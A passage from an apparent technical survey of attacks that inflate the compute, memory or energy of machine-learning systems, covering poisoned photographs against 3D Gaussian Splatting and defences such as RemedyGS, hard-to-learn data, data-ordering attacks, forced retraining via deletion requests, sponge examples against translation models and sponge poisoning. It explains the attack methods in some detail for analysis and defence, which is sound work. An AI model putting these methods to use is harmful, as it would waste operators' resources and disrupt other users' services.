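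The damage occurs because densification adds Gaussians to specks as well as to real details, so the specks use up much of the number allowed. Li and colleagues observed that the sharpened regions take Gaussians from the rest of the scene and leave some areas with none.

The table probably overstates the loss from a limit. The poisoned run without a limit scored almost the same as the clean run, which would be strange if Lu and colleagues had compared it with clean photographs. If they compared it with the poisoned ones, a limited run also loses points for leaving out the attacker's specks, which customers don't want. Li and colleagues compared their results with clean photographs. Their *room* scene scored 31.7 dB when clean, 26.5 dB when poisoned, and 23.2 dB when poisoned and held to about 2.1 million Gaussians. By that measure, the limit lowers the score by about 3 dB, in addition to the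 5 dB lost to poisoning.

### Why one limit cannot suit every scene

Chen and colleagues' clean runs used from 0.17 million Gaussians for the synthetic object *materials* to 5.8 million for *bicycle*. A limit of 6 million works tolerably for the poisoned *room*, but Lu and colleagues got only 20.33 dB with it on the poisoned *bicycle*, where the Gaussians must reproduce real grass and leaves as well as specks.

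Chen and colleagues tested a much tighter limit of 0.8 million Gaussians on every scene. It made almost no difference to the quality of the synthetic objects they list, but the quality of the poisoned *garden* fell from 24.6 to 19.0 dB and that of *Panther*, a scene from Tanks and Temples, from 25.3 to 17.0 dB. Of their 38 scenes, 26 use more than 0.8 million Gaussians with clean photographs, so this limit would also degrade honest customers' work. A looser limit can miss an attack. The poisoned *hotdog* peaked at 28 GB with only 1.13 million Gaussians, so it would never have reached a limit of 6 million.

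A service could instead set a limit for each scene. *Taming 3DGS* (2024) bases the limit on the number of 3D points that structure-from-motion finds, allowing twice that many Gaussians for small indoor scenes. It adds Gaussians only where they help most until it reaches the limit exactly, and its quality is competitive with ordinary 3DGS. *3D Gaussian Splatting as Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (Kheradmand, Rebain and colleagues, 2024) lets the operator choose the number of Gaussians directly. It replaces the usual cloning and splitting by moving nearly transparent Gaussians to places where useful ones already sit, then adjusting their opacity and size so that the picture barely changes. For example, if one Gaussian with an opacity of 0.95 becomes four in the same spot, each gets $1-(1-0.95)^{1/4} \approx 0.53$.

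Both methods reduce the harm a limit does to unpoisoned scenes. Neither was designed to resist poisoning, and with a fixed number of Gaussians, the specks would still use some that real detail needs. A limit based on structure-from-motion can also be manipulated, because the points come from the poisoned photographs. Specks that match across views might produce more points and so raise the limit.

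### Smoothing the photographs

Smoothing removes the specks before training starts. A Gaussian filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. With weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, each pixel that has two neighbours in the speckled row 84, 116, 84, 116 becomes 100. The filter also removes real texture, so a woven cloth that alternated between 84 and 116 would become a flat grey.

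Smoothing limits memory use well enough. In Li and colleagues' tests on poisoned Mip-NeRF 360 scenes, it cut average peak memory from 24.0 to 9.1 GB. This was below the 12.1 GB of the clean runs, which suggests that smoothing removed real texture along with the specks.

The loss of quality from smoothing varies greatly between scenes. With clean photographs, it was about 0.3 dB for *bonsai* and 0.5 dB for *kitchen*, but *chair* fell from 35.8 to 27.1 dB and *ficus*, a potted plant with thin leaves, from 35.5 to 22.9 dB. Lu and colleagues saw a similar drop on *chair*, from 36.9 to about 25 dB, with either a Gaussian filter or a bilateral one, which is meant to preserve edges by averaging mainly pixels of similar colour. It is hard to explain why Li and colleagues report a far better result for *ficus*, 31.4 dB, when they smoothed the poisoned photographs than when they smoothed the clean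 ones. The settings may have differed, so I wouldn't rely heavily on the exact size of the *ficus* loss.

### How RemedyGS restores an image

RemedyGS (Li et al., CVPR 2026) tries to avoid both problems by treating only suspicious photographs and by learning what the attack does to them. It works before training, so the service can keep its existing version of 3DGS.

A small neural network called the detector examines each photograph. Its four convolutional layers respond to local patterns, so they can pick up the unnatural fine texture that raising total variation leaves across an image. To train it, Li and colleagues ran Poison-splat on 320 scenes from DL3DV, a large collection of real captures, and obtained about a million pairs of clean and poisoned images. The detector correctly classified 94.0% of images from Tanks and Temples, 97.4% from NeRF-Synthetic and 99.4% from Mip-NeRF 360.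 The published scores don't separate missed attacks, which harm the operator, from false alarms, which harm honest customers.

Photographs that the detector flags go to the purifier. Its encoder condenses the image into features through five convolutional layers, and its decoder builds a clean image from them. Condensing loses fine detail, so "skip connections" carry information from the encoder directly to the decoder, which adds it to its own. Training minimises the squared difference between the purified image and the clean original:

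$$\min_{\phi,\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\| V_{\text{clean}} - g_\theta(f_\phi(V_{\text{poisoned}})) \big\|^2$$

where $f_\phi$ is the encoder and $g_\theta$ the decoder.

Training with squared error is known to produce blurry images. If a poisoned pixel could equally well have been 80 or 120 originally, predicting 100 minimizes the expected error, and averaging like this across the whole picture blurs it. Li and colleagues therefore added adversarial training, which here means training two networks against each other. A discriminator learns to tell purified images from clean ones, and the purifier learns to produce images that the discriminator mistakes for clean ones. Because the discriminator can detect blur, the purifier has to produce plausible texture. The full training objective also includes LPIPS, which measures how different two images look by comparing their features in another neural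 network.

Adversarial training improves the results only slightly, despite its prominence in the design. On *chair*, a purifier without skip connections reached 31.0 dB. Adding skip connections raised this to 33.9 dB, and adding adversarial training raised it to 34.3 dB. On *room*, adversarial training added only 0.1 dB, though LPIPS also improved slightly.

### How well it works

Li and colleagues' white-box test used the original 3DGS software and the constrained attack. These are their averages for Mip-NeRF 360, with PSNR measured against clean photographs:

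| Photographs and defence | Gaussians (millions) | Peak memory (MB) | Time (minutes) | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, none | 3.18 | 12,136 | 25.4 | 27.5 |
| Poisoned, none | 7.04 | 23,961 | 40.6 | 24.7 |
| Poisoned, limit on Gaussians | 3.77 | 13,237 | 24.9 | 22.6 |
| Poisoned, smoothing | 1.70 | 9,083 | 18.9 | 26.4 |
| Poisoned, RemedyGS | 2.50 | 10,630 | 24.6 | 27.3 |

RemedyGS comes within 0.2 dB of the clean result. Smoothing also does better here than its reputation suggests, beating no defence by almost 2 dB. On the synthetic objects, RemedyGS cut memory use from 11.3 GB to 4.6 GB, close to the clean level of 4.3 GB. It recovered only about half of the lost time, as training took 10.2 minutes, compared with 7.3 for clean photographs and 12.9 for poisoned ones.

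The black-box test used Scaffold-GS as the victim, on four indoor scenes. RemedyGS beat smoothing by 1.1 to 1.3 dB on *bonsai*, *kitchen* and *room* and by 0.6 dB on *counter*. Peak memory use was 8.9 to 10.7 GB, close to that with smoothing. Li and colleagues summarise the quality gain as more than 1 dB over naive defences, but smoothing was the only naive defence they tested in this setting. With RemedyGS, all four scenes were still 0.6 to 1.3 dB below the clean result.

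The defence reduces reconstruction quality only slightly for honest customers, at least in the four clean scenes for which Li and colleagues report it. Quality was unchanged for *chair* and *bonsai* and nearly unchanged for *kitchen*, but it fell by 1.1 dB for *ficus*, presumably because the detector flagged some of that scene's photographs. The purifier was trained only on poisoned inputs, so it may alter clean photographs as if they contained specks.

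Chen and colleagues' defence works inside training instead. Every 100 steps it scores the Gaussians and deletes the lowest-scoring 3 to 5%, which are very thin in at least one direction and contribute to few pixels. It also adds a loss term that discourages fine texture running mainly in a few directions. Together these cut the average peak memory for poisoned Mip-NeRF 360 scenes from 24.4 to 11.5 GB. But the defence has no detector, so it prunes clean scenes too. The clean *bicycle* went from 5.8 to 1.3 million Gaussians. RemedyGS also recovers more image quality where the two sets of tests overlap. Scores without a defence are nearly the same in both sets, but RemedyGS reached 31.3 dB on the poisoned *bonsai* and 27.4 dB on *Barn*, compared with 29.1 and 25.9 dB for the pruning defence.

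### Attackers who adapt

A defence that catches most of the poisoned photographs removes most of the extra memory use. When Li and colleagues left 10% of a scene's poisoned photographs unpurified, memory use for *room* still peaked at 11.0 GB. In Lu and colleagues' own tests of partial poisoning, *room* used 12.6 GB with a fifth of the photographs poisoned and 18.8 GB with three fifths, compared with 12.3 GB with none.

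That helps only if the detector's mistakes are scattered, and an attacker who finds a texture that it overlooks can use it in every photograph. Li and colleagues tried an adaptive attack, which maximises total variation while keeping the poisoned images statistically close to the clean ones. On the *chair* scene, RemedyGS kept memory use at 4.8 to 4.9 GB, compared with 8.4 to 8.8 GB without it. The PSNR was 32.6 to 33.3 dB, somewhat below the 34.3 dB for the ordinary attack. Structural similarity fell much further, from 0.97 to between 0.51 and 0.62, so the purifier evidently left much of the disturbance behind.

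This is fairly weak evidence of robustness. The test covered two synthetic objects, and one of them, *ficus*, gained few Gaussians from this attack even without the defence. The added term also made the attack on *chair* consume less of the victim's computing resources than the ordinary version. Most importantly, the attacker never optimised against the detector or the purifier themselves. Both are neural networks, so someone with a copy could compute which pixel changes would get a poisoned photograph past them.

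A simpler way to evade the detector would be to weaken the attack, since fainter specks ought to be harder to detect. Li and colleagues only raised the strength above the usual limit of 16 per colour value, and the detector stayed above 99% accuracy on Mip-NeRF 360 at strengths of 50 to 150. But Lu and colleagues found that a limit of 8 still raises memory use from 12.3 to 19.5 GB for *room* and from 3.3 to 10.4 GB for *hotdog*.

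### Combining the remedies on a 24 GB card

A purifier that occasionally fails can still reduce the average job time under attack, but it can't prevent every out-of-memory crash. Suppose it fails completely on one poisoned upload in twenty. Using Li and colleagues' times for *room*, 23.9 minutes purified and 48.1 minutes poisoned, the average job takes 25.1 minutes, only slightly longer than if the purifier always worked. But one job in twenty still needs over 46 GB of memory and crashes on a 24 GB card.

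A limit works even when poisoned images go undetected, but it caps only the quantity it is set on. The number of Gaussians doesn't determine peak memory, so the service has to limit memory directly.

The following design is the author's own illustration, worked out from the published measurements and untested:

1. The detector checks every photograph, and the purifier restores those it flags. The service doesn't reject them, because a false alarm would then cost an honest customer the whole job.
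2. Before each round of densification, the software checks its GPU memory. At 18,000 MB it stops adding Gaussians but continues training.
3. At 22,000 MB the job ends, and the service does not restart it automatically.
4. Any job still running after 60 minutes also ends.

The most demanding clean scene, *bicycle*, peaks at about 17,700 MB, so none of the 38 clean scenes would reach even the lower memory limit. The slowest clean scene took 34 minutes on Chen and colleagues' hardware. The hard limit is still necessary because a single round can add many Gaussians, and the lists of splats per tile can grow after densification stops. The 4,000 MB between the two limits would hold about four million new Gaussians if the lists stayed the same size.

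If someone uploads the poisoned *room* scene and the detector works, the job's memory use peaks at about 11 GB and the reconstruction reaches a PSNR of about 31 dB. If the attacker fools the detector on every photograph, densification stops at 18,000 MB, which in Lu and colleagues' tests corresponds to 3 to 4 million Gaussians and a PSNR of 22 to 24 dB. The reconstruction is poor, but the GPU keeps working and other customers' jobs can still run.

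An honest customer whose scene is more detailed than *bicycle* would hit the same limit and lose real detail. The service could offer to rerun the job on a larger GPU, either at a higher price or after a person has looked at the photographs.

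## Poisoning that raises the cost of other training jobs

In 3D Gaussian Splatting, the photographs help determine how large the model becomes. In most other training jobs, the developer fixes the model's size in advance, along with the batch size (how many examples the software processes together), the length of each input and the number of steps. Poisoned data may ruin the model that such a job produces, but each step involves the same arithmetic as on clean data, so the cost doesn't change:

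$$\text{GPU-hours} = \frac{\text{GPUs} \times \text{steps} \times \text{seconds per step}}{3600}$$

Suppose a training job runs on 8 GPUs for 45,000 steps of half a second each. Poisoning can raise its cost only by increasing one of these numbers or by forcing the developer to train again.

| Effect of the poisoned data | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| None of the numbers changes | 50 |
| The job stops at a target accuracy and now needs 60,000 steps to reach it | 67 |
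| Longer inputs or a larger model slow each step to 0.8 seconds | 80 |
| The developer has to retrain once from scratch | 100 |

Sponge poisoning, another attack on training, raises the cost of running the finished model instead.

### Images that are hard to learn

Many developers stop training when accuracy reaches a target or stops improving, so an attacker can prolong the job by making the data harder to learn. Chen and Li tested this on image classifiers in *Stealthy Energy Consumption-oriented Attacks on Training Stage in Deep Learning* (2023). Their attack is the one on training time that Brachemi Meftah and colleagues list in their survey.

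A classifier assigns a probability to each possible class, and for a clear photograph of a truck, it assigns nearly all the probability to "truck". Chen and Li altered such photographs until "truck" got only about 15% and each of the nine other classes got about 9%. "Truck" is still the most probable class and the label is still correct, so the image looks like a legitimate but difficult example. Chen and Li expected a network to need more epochs (passes through the training data) to learn from these images.

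The attacker first trains a surrogate, a network that stands in for the victim's, then changes each image in up to 200 small steps, each moving the surrogate's probabilities closer to the target. No pixel value may change by more than 0.2 in total. If the values run from 0 to 1, that is 51 on the usual 255-point scale, about three times the limit in the main Poison-splat experiments. The attacker keeps only images that the surrogate still classifies correctly, and swaps them for the originals in the training set. The number of images stays the same, so an epoch takes as much computation as before.

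Chen and Li replaced 2, 10 or 18% of the images in two collections, CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and SVHN (house numbers). The victim used the same network design as the surrogate, ResNet-50, in the white-box tests and a different one in the black-box tests.

Training stopped after 60 epochs without improvement. Under this rule, poisoning 18% of CIFAR-10 made ResNet-50 train for 28% or 32% more epochs, depending on how the attacker had trained the surrogate. Other results varied widely. VGG-13, one of the black-box networks, trained for 31% more epochs with 2% of the images poisoned, 4% more with 10% and 35% more with 18%. In a few tests, the poisoned job finished sooner than the clean one. The stopping rule probably explains much of this variation, because one slightly better score late in training resets the count and can extend training by as many as 60 epochs.

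The increase of up to 88% reported in the abstract comes from jobs that stopped at a target accuracy. Chen and Li publish only percentages, but those for each target are all multiples of a single fraction, such as 1/16 or 1/101, whose denominator is the number of epochs the clean run took. The table shows the epoch counts reconstructed this way for the ResNet-50 test that produced the 88% figure, with 18% of CIFAR-10 poisoned.

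| Target accuracy | Clean epochs | Poisoned epochs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87% | 16 | 15 | −6% |
| 88% | 16 | 22 | +38% |
| 89% | 16 | 30 | +88% |
| 90% | 26 | 44 | +69% |
| 92% | 56 | 83 | +48% |
| 93% | 101 | 123 | +22% |

The clean run evidently got lucky, passing 87, 88 and 89% accuracy in a single epoch. The headline figure compares the poisoned run with that epoch, and the actual difference is 14 epochs. At 93%, close to the best this network achieves, the attack adds 22 epochs to a much longer job.

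The increase in epochs was even larger on SVHN, at 974%. By the same reconstruction, the clean network reached 94% accuracy after 23 epochs and the poisoned one after 247. But the clean network's best score was only 94.36%, so a slight loss of accuracy could delay the target almost indefinitely. When 10% of the images were poisoned instead of 18%, the increase was only 39%. Chen and Li report no spread across repeated runs, so it is hard to separate the attack's effect from chance. For ResNet-50 at the higher CIFAR-10 targets, an increase of 20 to 50% seems a fair estimate, with a loss of accuracy of less than one percentage point.

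The attacker's preparation also takes a lot of computation. The attacker must first train the surrogate, and altering 10,000 images in up to 200 steps each then requires as many as 2 million passes through it, roughly the work of 40 epochs on CIFAR-10. Against one victim, the attack would usually use more computation than it wastes. An attacker who poisons a popular public dataset could do this work once and waste computation for everyone who trains on it.

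### Clean data in a harmful order

An attacker can slow learning without altering any data. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues changed only the order in which a network received its training examples.

Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts the weights after every batch. It relies on random batches, so that each one roughly represents the whole dataset. By the end of an epoch, the weights are approximately

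$$\theta_{\text{end}} \approx \theta_{\text{start}} - \eta \sum_{j} g_j + \eta^2 \sum_{j}\sum_{k<j} H_j\, g_k$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of each adjustment. For batch $j$, $g_j$ is the gradient of the loss at the starting weights, and $H_j$ describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. The first sum is the same in any order. The double sum depends on which batches came earlier, and the attack exploits this.

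The attacker watches the first epoch and trains a small surrogate model on the same batches. After that, the attacker ranks the examples from easy to hard by the surrogate's loss and feeds them to the victim in a harmful order, such as easiest first. One version rearranges whole batches, while another also moves examples between batches. In an extreme case, each batch contains only one class, and the network loses much of what it had learned about the others.

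On CIFAR-10, a clean run of 100 epochs reached 90.5% accuracy. Rearranging whole batches throughout training lowered this to about 79%. When the attacker regrouped the examples, the network did little better than random guessing in almost every epoch after the first. Its best scores, 26 to 31%, came from the first epoch, when the attacker was still only watching. When the software drew fresh random batches each epoch, rearranging whole batches lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points, but regrouping the examples still did severe damage. Rearranging whole batches also did little harm on AGNews, a collection of news texts.

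Shumailov and colleagues also attacked only the tenth epoch of training. After 100 epochs, the network that had received its batches from easy to hard was still 3 percentage points less accurate. They call this an attack on availability, but they measured lost accuracy, not GPU-hours. If the victim always trains for 100 epochs, the training cost stays the same. It rises if the victim notices the poor result and trains for longer, and it doubles if they restart from scratch.

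The attack is black-box in that the attacker needs neither the model nor prior knowledge of the data, but the attacker must control something that delivers the data, such as the operating system, the disk, the distributed storage or the code that draws random batches. Chen and Li object that most training software shuffles its data by default. Shuffling defeats someone who only publishes a dataset in a bad order, but not an attacker who controls the shuffling. Someone with that much access could waste GPU time more directly by slowing the disk's responses, though the victim would notice that more easily.

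Adding crafted samples can harm training even when the victim shuffles the data. *Let the Neurons Die* (2026) reports that adding 200 such samples can leave accuracy 10% lower after five epochs. Because the number of epochs was fixed, this result also measures slower learning. Any extra cost would depend on how the victim responds.

### Deletion requests that force retraining

Privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR let people demand that an organisation erase their data. But a model trained on a record may still reflect it after the record is deleted from the database. Retraining without the record solves this, but requires the full computation of training again. "Machine unlearning" tries to remove the record's influence with less computation. In *Hard to Forget*, Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2021) showed how planted records can take away much of this saving.

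They attacked a method that Guo and colleagues had published in 2020 for linear models, a simple class of models that give each input feature a single weight. When someone asks for a deletion, the software estimates how the weights would have differed without the record and adjusts them accordingly. This takes about a thousandth of the time of full retraining. The estimate is slightly wrong, and random noise added during the original training hides small errors. The software therefore keeps a running upper bound on the accumulated error, $\beta$, and raises it at each deletion:

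$$\beta \leftarrow \beta + \gamma\,\|X\|_2\,\|\Delta\theta\|_2\,\|X\Delta\theta\|_2$$

Here $X$ is the remaining data, $\Delta\theta$ is the adjustment to the weights and $\gamma$ is a constant that depends on the loss function. Once $\beta$ passes a set limit, the noise may no longer hide the error, so the software retrains from scratch and resets $\beta$ to zero.

Deleting a record that strongly influences the model requires a large adjustment, which uses up the allowance faster. The attacker opens accounts, contributes correctly labelled images that have been slightly altered to have as much influence as possible, and later asks for the images to be deleted one by one.

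Marchant and colleagues measured the retrain interval, the number of deletions the software handles with updates that take little computation before it has to retrain. The last column below gives the estimated amplification factor for computation per deletion, assuming one retraining takes as much computation as 1,000 of those updates.

| Data | Interval, ordinary records | Interval, planted records | Estimated amplification |
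|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 71.6 | 18.5 | 3.5× |
| Only the digits 3 and 8 | 132 | 8.15 | 13× |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 119 | 38.9 | 2.8× |
| Motion-sensor readings | 42.2 | 8.95 | 4.2× |

At the rate for the digits 3 and 8, deleting 500 planted records would force about 55 retrainings, compared with about 4 for deleting 500 ordinary records. Before the deletions, the attack had almost no effect on accuracy.

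The white-box attacker in these tests could see the other users' data and the trained model. A grey-box attacker, who knew only the type of model and had similar data, did just as well. The fastest method that worked nearly as well as the best took about 9 seconds to prepare the images. The victim probably lost little time in absolute terms too, since these models are quick to retrain.

An operator can make the model less sensitive to individual records, but this lowers accuracy somewhat. In tests on the digits 3 and 8, the strongest settings let the software handle 512 planted deletions before retraining, but accuracy fell from about 95% to 92%. Filtering out influential records would also remove some honest ones. Processing deletions in daily batches would help more, if the law allows the delay, because each day's requests could then trigger at most one retraining.

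Refusing suspicious requests is risky when honest users have a legal right to deletion. *Unlearn and Burn* (2024) studied false deletion requests meant to ruin a model's accuracy, and found that none of six verification schemes could filter them out without severely harming legitimate requests.

The attack works only when the amount of computation needed for unlearning depends on the data. Marchant and colleagues note that some simple models, including ordinary linear regression, can delete any record with a fixed amount of computation. Some methods for deep networks also run for a set number of steps, though without a guarantee that they remove the record's influence. The measured increases are therefore weak evidence of how much computation deletion from a large language model would take.

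People who only send queries may also be able to trigger unlearning. *ERASER* (2023) describes a service that combines the predictions of several models and may have to carry out unlearning when the models disagree. An attacker can submit random noise, on which the models are likely to disagree. The operator could screen such inputs beforehand or discard them afterwards, replying with a standard message that the service is unavailable.

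### Fine-tuning, federated training and reinforcement learning

All six training-stage attacks in Brachemi Meftah and colleagues' table target image networks. Training data can also affect the cost of the other kinds of jobs below, but these examples are calculated from how the jobs work, not taken from demonstrated attacks.

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on new examples. Text examples vary in length, so some software pads every example in a batch to the length of the longest. Suppose that each batch holds 32 examples of 200 tokens, and an attacker makes 1% of the examples 4,000 tokens long. About 28% of the batches will contain at least one long example and take 20 times the usual computation, so the whole job will take about six times as much. Without padding, the same examples would add only 19% to the computation. A service that bills only for real tokens has to pay for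 the padding itself. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) uses "denial-of-service" differently, for a hidden trigger that spoils the model's output.

In federated training, many devices train on their own data and a server combines their updates in rounds. A participant with hard-to-learn data might increase the number of rounds needed to reach a target accuracy, and each extra round would use computation and battery power on every participating device. If the number of rounds is fixed, the same data could make the model worse but couldn't add rounds.

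Reinforcement learning trains a language model by having it write answers, scoring them, and adjusting its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Poisoned prompts that draw out long answers would slow each step, and a poisoned scoring model that gives longer answers higher scores could make answers grow throughout training. If 255 answers in a batch end by 1,000 tokens and one runs to 16,000, a system that waits for every answer could take up to about 16 times as long to generate the batch as it would without the long one. A limit on answer length would bound the delay, but it would also cut off legitimate answers that need more tokens.

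## Removing the savings of sparse and early-exit networks

Image classifiers use less computation when the hardware skips multiplications by zero or when the network stops as soon as its confidence in an answer is high enough. An attacker can remove these savings but can't raise the computation much above what the full network needs without them.

### How each saving works and where it ends

Each neuron in a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs. Many image networks then apply a function called ReLU, which keeps positive results and replaces negative ones with zero. The outputs are the network's activations, and the share of them that are zero is its activation sparsity. Zero times any weight is zero, so a suitable chip can skip the multiplication and some of the memory traffic.

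Suppose that ten activations each feed 100 multiplications in the next layer. If six of them are zero, the chip performs 400 multiplications instead of 1,000. An input that leaves only one zero makes it perform 900, an amplification factor of 2.25 in multiplications. With no zeros left, the factor is 2.5, and no input can raise it further. More generally, if a network on clean inputs uses a fraction $r$ of the energy it would need without skipping, the highest possible factor is

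$$A_{\max} = \frac{1}{r}$$

Researchers call $r$ the energy ratio.

An early-exit network has small classifiers, called exits, at several depths. Each exit assigns a probability to every class, and the network stops if the highest probability passes a threshold. Suppose a network has ten blocks that each take the same amount of computation. If 80% of ordinary images exit after two blocks and the rest go through all ten, the average is 3.6 blocks. An attacker who makes every image go through all ten raises the computation 2.8-fold. The exits also take some computation, and Gu and colleagues note that an adaptive network under attack can use more than its fixed equivalent.

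### Sponge examples

*Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons why inputs of the same size can differ greatly in the energy and time they take to process. The first is activation sparsity, and the second is that texts with the same number of characters can require different amounts of work from a language model. The software first splits text into tokens using a dictionary of common word fragments, and unfamiliar text needs more tokens. For example, "Athazagoraphobia" takes four tokens, but a single typing error raises this to seven. Strange text can also make the model write a longer output.

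Shumailov and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to find inputs that take more time or energy to process. The algorithm starts with a pool of random texts or images, scores each one, and keeps the top 10% as parents. A white-box attacker scores each candidate by an estimate of the operations it causes, while a black-box attacker measures time or energy. For text, the algorithm creates new candidates by joining the left part of one parent to the right part of another and changing some words at random. For images, a white-box attacker can also use L-BFGS, a gradient method that adjusts the pixels to make activations larger.

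The results on language models varied greatly by task. The table gives amplification factors, meaning the measured GPU energy for attack inputs divided by that for natural text of the same size.

| Task and input size | Natural text (joules) | Random text | Sponge example |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German translation, 15 | 8.6 | 1.6× | 27.8× |
| English–French translation, 15 | 9.5 | 2.7× | 4.3× |
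| Working out what a pronoun refers to, 50 | 6.0 | 13.5× | 26.6× |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical, 15 | 2.9 | 1.06× | 1.11× |

The widely quoted factor of about 30 therefore describes the most vulnerable tasks. Random text, which needs no search, achieved half the effect on the pronoun task. Sponge examples lost most of their effect when Shumailov and colleagues tried them on translation models other than the ones they were built for, raising energy or time 1.6- to 3.3-fold.

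Shumailov and colleagues also attacked Microsoft Azure's commercial translator with inputs of 50 characters. They could observe only its response times. The genetic algorithm found inputs that took up to 6 seconds, compared with an average of 1 millisecond for natural text, and some of the translations ran to thousands of characters. The researchers paid for the queries, about 200,000 in all for experiments and testing.

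The slowest reply time, 6 seconds, is more informative than the factor of 6,000, which comes from dividing it by an average reply time. The 1-millisecond baseline is also very low, since the researchers' own GPU took about 56 milliseconds to translate ordinary text. They suspected that Azure was reusing stored answers, which could explain part of the difference.

### Why image classifiers lose so little

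On image classifiers, Shumailov and colleagues increased energy use by only 1 to 3%. One reason is that sparsity was saving these networks little energy to begin with. ResNet-18 had an energy ratio of 0.871 on natural images, so even a perfect attack could add no more than 15%. The best sponge images raised the share of non-zero values from 60 to 69% among ReLU outputs, but only from 86.9 to 89.6% across all values inside the network. The 3% figure comes from a simulated chip, because the differences were too small to measure reliably on a real GPU.

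Later researchers disagree about how well these results hold up. Te Lintelo, Koffas and Picek (2024), in *The SkipSponge Attack*, report that they failed to reproduce the sponge-example results and that the complete code isn't public. Müller and Quiring (2024), in *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, reimplemented both image attacks. Their activation densities (the share of non-zero values) differed from the published ones by less than 0.04 on average. This supports the modest image results but has no bearing on the 30-fold figure, because they tested only image classifiers.

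Müller and Quiring also explained why the image attacks work. The images that required more computation were mostly areas of uniform colour. The early layers of a classifier look for patterns such as edges, and in uniform areas they give values close to zero. Batch normalisation then rescales these values and shifts them, more often up than down, before they reach ReLU. If a uniform image gives values between −0.1 and 0.1 and the shift adds 0.2, every value becomes positive. If a busy image gives values spread evenly between −5 and 5, the same shift leaves 48% of them negative, and ReLU turns those into zeros.

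An attacker can increase activation density without running a search. Müller and Quiring made almost plain images by drawing pixels at random from a very narrow range around one colour. On ResNet-18, these images gave an average density of 0.71 after ReLU, compared with 0.67 for both earlier attacks and 0.59 for natural images. They also picked the 100 photographs that produced the highest density from a standard collection, and these reached 0.68. A service can't reject such photographs as malformed, because they are ordinary pictures.

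The same idea extends to spiking networks, in which neurons communicate by brief pulses and use little energy between them. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) tested a single disturbance that an attacker can add to any input. It increased the number of pulses by 33% on one dataset and 5% on another. It also lowered accuracy, from 76% to 66% and from 87% to 81%, so an operator who monitors accuracy might notice the attack.

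### Sponge poisoning

A sponge example makes a network use more energy on only one input, so the attacker has to keep sending them. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) moved the attack into training, so that the finished network uses more energy on every ordinary input. The attacker is either a company that trains the network for the victim or a participant in federated training. The attacker has to change how the training software updates the weights, because poisoning the data alone isn't enough.

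Ordinary training minimises the loss $\mathcal{L}$, from which the attacker subtracts a reward for non-zero activations:

$$\min_{w} \sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}} \mathcal{L}(x,y,w) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{P}} E(x,w)$$

Here $w$ stands for the weights, $\mathcal{D}$ for the training data, and $\mathcal{P}$ for the small part of it on which the attacker controls the updates. A larger $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on energy and less on accuracy. The reward $E$ adds up a score for every activation $\phi$ in the network:

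$$\frac{\phi^2}{\phi^2+\sigma}$$

With $\sigma = 0.0001$, an activation of 0 scores 0, one of 0.1 scores 0.99, and one of 5 scores almost exactly 1. The attacker therefore gains nearly as much from a small activation as from a large one, which suits the attack because a chip can skip only zeros. When Cinà and colleagues instead rewarded the size of activations, as the L-BFGS attack had done, energy use hardly rose. On one network, energy use fell by a quarter and accuracy dropped from 77% to 19%.

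The table shows their strongest attacks, in which the attacker controls 15% of the updates. The second-to-last column gives the ceiling, $1/r$ for the clean network.

| Data and network | Energy ratio, clean → poisoned | Energy factor | Ceiling | Accuracy, clean → poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.749 → 0.922 | 1.23× | 1.34× | 92.3% → 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.689 → 0.894 | 1.30× | 1.45× | 88.0% → 87.9% |
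| Road signs, ResNet-18 | 0.767 → 0.967 | 1.26× | 1.30× | 94.7% → 92.9% |
| Road signs, VGG-16 | 0.708 → 0.956 | 1.35× | 1.41× | 93.3% → 93.2% |
| Faces, ResNet-18 | 0.673 → 0.978 | 1.46× | 1.49× | 76.2% → 78.1% |
| Faces, VGG-16 | 0.627 → 0.984 | 1.57× | 1.59× | 77.1% → 79.7% |

On face images, the attack removed nearly all of the saving, and accuracy improved. Controlling 5% of the updates worked almost as well as controlling 15%, with factors from 1.22 to 1.56.

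All these energy figures come from the simulator that Shumailov and colleagues built. It counts multiplications and memory accesses, assigning a fixed 3.7 picojoules to each multiplication and 1,950 to each number fetched from main memory. Shumailov and colleagues write that real hardware already uses the techniques it simulates, but te Lintelo and colleagues object that nobody ever built the zero-skipping chips cited in earlier sponge studies.

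According to te Lintelo and colleagues, Paul and Kourtellis found that sponge poisoning on phones increased inference time by an average of 13% and drained the battery 15% faster on low-end devices. *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (2023) also reports that the attack affects modern phone processors with built-in accelerators. The phone figures are well below the simulator's 57% but are probably a better guide to what a victim would notice today.

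### Editing a finished model

SkipSponge, the attack by te Lintelo and colleagues, needs no control over training. The attacker takes a trained network and raises some of its biases, the constants that neurons add to their weighted sums. The attacker could be an insider or someone who uploads an altered copy of a popular model to a hosting site.

Suppose a neuron gives −3, −1, 2 and 5 on four images, so ReLU outputs two zeros. Their standard deviation is about 3. The attacker raises the bias by half of that, 1.5, and the values become −1.5, 0.5, 3.5 and 6.5, which leaves only one zero. The attacker then measures the network's accuracy and energy again. If accuracy has fallen too far or energy hasn't risen, the attacker undoes the last change and moves on to the next bias. The attacker starts in the earliest layers, where each bias affects the most activations, with the neurons whose average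 values are most negative.

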